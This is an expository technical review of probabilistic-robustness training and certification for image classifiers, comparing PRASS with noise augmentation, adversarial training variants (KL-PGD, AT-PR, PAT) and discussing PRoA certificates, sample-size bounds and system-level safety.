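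Adversarial training can also be improved with a variant called KL-PGD, which uses the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, whereas PGD uses the one that most raises the loss on the correct label. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, KL-PGD reached 87.6 percent clean accuracy, nearly 4 points more than PGD, with almost the same stability. Multiplying its clean accuracy by its stability gives about 87 percent under faint noise and 85 percent under strong noise.

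### The missing comparison with plain noise

The method in the table's second row is the simplest of all. Wang, Webb and Rainforth proposed it in their work on statistical robustness. Each time an image comes up in training, the program adds one random perturbation and updates the network on the ordinary loss:

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(f(x+\delta),y)\big]$$

PRASS would reduce to adding noise to training images if the tilt ζ were close to zero and there were no search for harmful noise. Comparing the two would therefore show what EVaR and the search add together. Tianle Zhang and colleagues describe adding noise as "one of the most widely-used training approaches" in this area, but they don't include it among their baselines.

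The omission matters because noise augmentation takes so little time. In PRBench, each pass through the CIFAR-10 training set took 3 seconds with noise augmentation, the same as ordinary training. PGD took 30 seconds, and Robey and colleagues' method took 61 because it draws 20 perturbations of every image. PRASS also samples repeatedly, so it is probably slow too.

The baseline for ordinary training also looks weak. Tianle Zhang and colleagues report 91.58 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 for their ordinary network and 92.21 percent for PRASS, but an ordinary ResNet-18 in PRBench reached 94.85 percent. The gap is larger on CIFAR-100, where the ordinary network in PRBench reached 76.0 percent, compared with 65.5 percent for theirs and 70.1 percent for PRASS. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified only 96.5 percent of its training images correctly, while PRASS reached 99.2 percent. This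 suggests that the ordinary network had not finished learning, and that better training settings might have removed PRASS's lead in clean accuracy.

Noise augmentation has a product of 92 percent on CIFAR-10 under faint noise, slightly above PRASS's probabilistic accuracy of 90.5 percent. On CIFAR-100 the figures are 70 and 65 percent. The methods can't be ranked from these numbers, because the two teams used different training settings and may have drawn their test noise differently. But the results make it doubtful that PRASS is worth its extra computation, and a direct comparison would be easy to run.

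PRBench does not provide that test, because Yi Zhang and colleagues apparently never ran PRASS. They describe it in their appendix, but a footnote groups EVaR with CVaR "given the conceptual similarity". The settings they list are for Robey and colleagues' CVaR method, with uniform noise, and include neither a tilt nor a search. Their conclusions about risk-based training are based on noise augmentation and CVaR, and PRASS could behave differently from both because of its search.

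PRASS's 4.27 percent accuracy under attack may overstate its robustness, because PGD is the only attack that Tianle Zhang and colleagues report for it. A network can resist one attack because its gradients point that attack in the wrong direction. The CVaR network classified 33 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under 20 steps of PGD, but its accuracy fell to zero under AutoAttack, a stronger set of standard attacks.

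### Two later methods

Ruan has since worked on AT-PR, a method that starts from adversarial training, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*. AT-PR trains on the widest region of errors around an image instead of the highest peak of the loss. For each image, it runs PGD from several starting points to find harmful perturbations, then moves from each one towards the nearest decision boundary and measures the distance. It trains the network on the perturbation farthest from a boundary, because random noise is more likely to land in a wide region of errors than in a narrow one.

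Yi Zhang and colleagues trained 38 networks and report larger gains in probabilistic robustness than worst-case training provides. In PRBench, AT-PR reached 86.4 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.8 percent for PGD, and was slightly more stable under noise. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.0 percent, lower than PGD's 46.3 percent. AT-PR took 160 seconds for each pass through the training set, more than five times as long as PGD and about 50 times as long as noise augmentation.

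*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, published by Andi Zhang and colleagues in September 2026, does not confirm AT-PR's advantage. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, AT-PR had lower clean accuracy than PGD (80.3 against 82.0 percent) and practically the same stability at a noise scale of 0.1. Their own method, PAT, finds perturbations by taking gradient steps that raise the loss while pulling the image back towards the original. It also adds random noise at every step. PAT therefore finds many harmful perturbations instead of settling on one peak.

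The theory behind PAT leads back to noise augmentation. Andi Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on probabilistic robustness from the divergence between two distributions, but most of the terms cancel, leaving Markov's inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}[\text{error}]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[L(f(x+\delta),y)]}{\ell}$$

Here δ is Gaussian noise and ℓ is the smallest loss that an error can produce. Ruan and colleagues hold ℓ fixed, so improving the bound means lowering the average loss under Gaussian noise, which is what noise augmentation does. Their convergence theorem has the same consequence, because with enough perturbations of each image, the exact version of their training gradient approaches the average gradient under the noise.

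The practical version uses one harmful perturbation per image and gives perturbations with large losses slightly less weight, whereas EVaR gives them more. The weight is proportional to e^(−βL), so with the suggested β of 0.001, a loss of 3 counts only 0.3 percent less than a loss of 0. Ruan and colleagues report that removing the weights lowered one CIFAR-100 network's stability under strong noise from 67.1 to 64.0 percent. It is hard to see how such small differences in weight could have that effect, and variation between training runs may account for part of it.

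On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, PAT was barely more stable than PGD training at a noise scale of 0.1 (95.5 against 95.3 percent) and clearly more stable at 0.2 (80.6 against 77.0 percent). The two methods had about the same clean accuracy (82.4 percent for PAT), but PAT's accuracy under a PGD attack was 13 points lower, at 32.5 percent. Andi Zhang and colleagues compared PAT with ordinary training and seven forms of adversarial training, but not with noise augmentation or PRASS.

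## How does PRASS relate to Ruan's work on certifying networks?

PRASS trains a network but does not provide guarantees about the trained network. To obtain a guarantee, Tianle Zhang and colleagues tested their trained networks with PRoA, a certification method that Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend had published two years earlier. Ruan's publication list on dblp includes certification papers from 2018 onwards, on images, text classifiers, 3D point clouds and reinforcement learning.

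### Certainty and statistical confidence

A certificate is a bound on a trained network's failures. Some certificates guarantee that no perturbation in a region causes an error. Others put the fraction of random perturbations that cause an error below γ, with a stated chance that this bound is wrong.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, sought certainty by computing the lowest and highest confidence that a network could give to a label when a few pixels were allowed to take any value. Their method relies on a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how fast the confidence can change as a pixel changes. Suppose K is 2 and the confidence is 0.9 at pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6. Between these values, the confidence can't fall below 0.7. The program next runs the network at 0.5, where the bound is lowest. If the confidence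 there is 0.88, the bound rises to 0.79. The program continues until the bound is close enough to the lowest confidence it has found. For several pixels, it nests one such search inside another.

In one example, they allowed eight pixels of a handwritten zero to vary. The network's confidence in "0" started at 99.95 percent and never fell below 74.36 percent. The other nine labels could therefore share at most 25.64 percent, so altering those pixels could not change the network's answer. With another network and an image of a nine, the confidence could fall to 1.8 percent. This proves that a harmful perturbation exists, but it doesn't show whether one combination of pixel values in ten is harmful or one in a billion.

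The difficulty of the search depends on the number of pixels that vary, not on the size of the network. Eight pixels are manageable, but PRASS allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to change. To save time, Ruan and colleagues estimate K from the steepest slope found so far, multiplied by a safety factor. The estimate becomes large enough if the search runs forever, but a search that stops may have missed a steeper slope, so its bound could be wrong. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), by Chi Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, uses the same estimate.

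Randomised smoothing also samples noise, but uses it to certify a radius within which no perturbation, however well chosen, changes the predicted label. The guarantee applies to a modified classifier, which returns the label the network most often gives to noisy copies of the image. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), the method requires thousands of runs of the network per image.

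### How PRoA certifies an image

In *PRoA*, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022) estimate how often random perturbations cause errors, using only the network's outputs. They study what they call functional perturbations, such as the rotation of an image when a car's camera shakes on a bumpy road. A rotation can change individual pixels by far more than 8/255. PRoA draws a random angle, say between −35 and 35 degrees, and rotates the image by it. It handles shifts, resizing, blur and changes of colour or brightness in the same way.

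For each image, PRoA proceeds as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean image and halve the difference between its two highest probabilities. Call the result d.
2. Draw a batch of random perturbations and run the network on each perturbed image.
3. Count a perturbation as harmless if every label's probability moved by less than d, since the top label must then stay on top. Count it as a failure otherwise.
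4. Compute the share q of failures among the n samples so far, and the margin of error h(n).
5. Certify the image if q + h(n) is at most γ, and reject it if q − h(n) is above γ. Otherwise draw another batch, up to a limit of 10,000 samples.

The margin is

$$h(n)=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\,\ln(\log_{1.1}n+1)+\ln(24/\eta)/1.8}{n}}$$

where η is the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. It comes from an adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. The ordinary version requires the developer to fix n in advance. PRoA checks after every batch and stops when the answer is clear, which gives it many chances to stop on a lucky run. The adaptive margin is wider because it has to hold at every n.

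The third step is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose the two highest probabilities are 60 and 20 percent, so that d is 20 percentage points. A perturbation that raises the higher one from 60 to 90 percent counts as a failure, even though it made the network more confident in the same answer.

Certificates for one kind of perturbation may not carry over to another. At γ = 0.05 and 99.99 percent confidence, PRoA certified 32.0 percent of CIFAR-10 images under rotation for an ordinary ResNet-18, but only 15.4 percent for an adversarially trained one. Under blur, the adversarially trained network did better, with 18.8 percent of images certified, compared with 3.4 percent for the ordinary network.

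### Certified accuracy of PRASS networks

For PRASS, Tianle Zhang and colleagues set the confidence at 1 − 10⁻¹⁰. Each verdict then has at most one chance in ten billion of being wrong, so even over 10,000 images the chance of any wrong verdict is at most one in a million. These are the CIFAR-10 results at γ = 0.05, in percent, beside the empirical scores from 200 perturbations per image:

| Training method | Empirical probabilistic accuracy | Certified accuracy |
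|---|---|---|
| PRASS (γ = 0.01) | 89.07 | 87.90 |
| Robey and colleagues (γ = 0.1) | 82.07 | 79.28 |
| Ordinary (ERM) | 82.34 | 76.84 |
| PGD | 78.97 | 72.08 |

PRASS also leads in certified accuracy, but on CIFAR-100 its lead over PGD is much smaller than in empirical accuracy. The better PRASS network scored 63.4 percent empirically to PGD's 50.1 percent, but 52.8 percent to PGD's 48.4 percent when certified. PGD also beat Robey and colleagues' method (46.8 percent) and ordinary training (33.9 percent), which is further evidence that adversarial training helps against noise.

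Certified accuracy should be lower than empirical accuracy because PRoA's test is stricter. It is lower in 89 of the 90 pairs of figures across the three datasets. The exception is the PRASS network trained with γ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10. At γ = 0.2, its certified accuracy is 91.33 percent and its empirical accuracy is 90.98 percent. Tianle Zhang and colleagues do not comment on this exception.

The 91.33 percent figure seems more likely to be a misprint than the result of certifying a different set of images. A figure of 89.33 would fit the neighbouring results, and the MNIST results for the same training method contain a clear error, an empirical score that falls from 98.95 to 98.23 percent when the tolerance is loosened from 0.05 to 0.1. A different set of images could also explain the figure. In the PRoA experiments, Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend certified 1,000 randomly chosen images, and some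 certified scores were higher than the accuracy under random perturbations. But 91.33 percent can't be a share of 1,000 images.

### How many samples a certificate needs

If n random perturbations cause no failures at all, there is a simpler way to certify an image. With a true failure rate of γ or more, the chance of seeing no failures is at most (1−γ)ⁿ. This has to be no larger than η, so

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\eta}{\ln(1-\gamma)}$$

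At PRASS's confidence level, a simple calculation can certify a failure rate below 5 percent with 449 samples, or below 1 percent with 2,292, provided the number of samples is fixed in advance and none of them fail. PRoA's own formula requires about 6,900 and 175,000. Most of the difference at 5 percent comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which does not depend on how rare failures are and would require about 4,700 samples even if the number were fixed in advance.

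With a limit of 10,000 samples, PRoA cannot certify a failure rate below 1 percent at this confidence. When the allowed failure rate is 5 percent, the margin after 10,000 samples is still 4.2 points, so PRoA certifies an image at that point only if at most 83 of the samples failed. An image with a true failure rate of 2 percent would usually get no verdict. If the PRASS experiments used the same limit, this accounts for some of the drop from empirical to certified accuracy. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) warns that such conservative bounds can lead developers to retrain or abandon networks that are safe enough.

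The empirical scores are much weaker evidence about any one image. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that n samples without a failure support a failure rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence, or 1.5 percent for 200 samples. At PRASS's confidence level, the same 200 samples support only a rate below about 11 percent. The empirical test also allows some failures. At γ = 0.1, an image on which 12 percent of perturbations cause errors would pass about one time in six.

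### Does a low EVaR amount to a certificate?

In principle, the quantity that PRASS minimises could certify a network. If a network mislabels an image, some other label is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label has a probability of at most one half. The cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, is then at least ln 2, or about 0.69. By Chernoff's inequality, for any tilt ζ,

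$$\mathbb{P}_{\delta}[\text{error}]\;\le\;\mathbb{P}_{\delta}[L\ge\ln 2]\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}[e^{\zeta L}]}{2^{\zeta}}$$

If the true EVaR, with γ as the divisor, is below ln 2, some ζ brings the right-hand side below γ, so the error probability is at most γ. With 1−γ as the divisor, as in the paper's equation 11, the same argument shows only that the error probability is at most 1−γ, which is 95 percent for γ = 0.05.

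The condition is very demanding. In the earlier example, harmful perturbations had a loss of 3 and the rest had none. A tolerance of γ = 0.1 allows 100,000 harmful perturbations in a million, but the EVaR would fall below ln 2 only if fewer than about 5 in a million were harmful.

Training gives only an estimate of the true EVaR, based on a limited number of perturbations. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a rare perturbation missing from the sample could make the true value far higher than the estimate. Counting errors avoids this problem because each sample adds at most one error. The estimates are also for training images, which the network has been adjusted to fit. The objective averages these estimates, so the average can be low even if some images have a high EVaR.

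Finally, each estimate applies only to the one Gaussian the search reached. If the search misses a more harmful Gaussian, the estimated risk will be too low. PRoA can deal with the other problems by drawing thousands of fresh perturbations of a test image, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

### Dependence on the assumed noise

Zheng Wang, Yi Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, measured how much this choice matters. They held a trained network fixed and trained a mixture of Gaussians to produce noise that makes the network misclassify images as often as possible within the pixel limit. The noise could depend on the image, its label, both or neither. They then drew noise from the mixture and recorded how often the network still classified test images correctly, counting only images it classified correctly without noise.

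For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PRASS's pixel limit of 8/255, 99.3 percent of predictions stayed correct under uniform noise, compared with between 86.5 and 95.0 percent under the learned noise, depending on what the noise could respond to. A certificate obtained under uniform noise would remain true, but it would not cover the learned noise.

Zheng Wang and colleagues' estimate is conservative, as they say, compared with the scores for fixed noise, but it is not a guaranteed minimum. Noise that can respond to both the image and its label should be at least as harmful as noise that can respond only to the label, yet the network scored 91.0 percent with the first kind and 86.5 percent with the second. The search therefore had not found the most harmful mixture. Allowing every distribution would bring back the worst case, as it would in PRASS, so the developer still has to decide which distributions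 are plausible.

### From a network to a safe system

A network with a certified accuracy of 87.90 percent at γ = 0.05 could still misclassify up to 16.5 percent of noisy images. It might fail on all of the 12.1 percent of images without a certificate and on nearly 5 percent of perturbations of the others. How dangerous this would be in a car depends on whether the errors persist from frame to frame and how the car responds.

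Zhao therefore argues that safety is a property of a whole system, including its backups, fail-safes and human supervision. Engineers first need a suitable measure of reliability. For flight control software, which runs continuously, it might be failures per hour, and for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, failures per demand. They then have to work out what the network must achieve, given how the other parts can catch its errors or fail along with it. Zhao says that finding a rigorous way to do this is an open research question.

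Sampling alone is unlikely to be enough where failures must be extremely rare. By the 3/n rule, certifying a failure probability below one in a billion at 95 percent confidence would take 3 billion samples without a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* proposes combining the two kinds of certificate by proving most cases correct with symbolic reasoning and sampling only the rest.

Ruan has also extended the reachability work from networks to the machines they control. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (2023), which Ruan wrote with Chi Zhang and Peipei Xu, bounds the behaviour of a controller and its machine together, provided that both are Lipschitz continuous. The analysis covers every starting state in a given range. It does not use an error rate such as γ, so it could not use a PRoA certificate directly.
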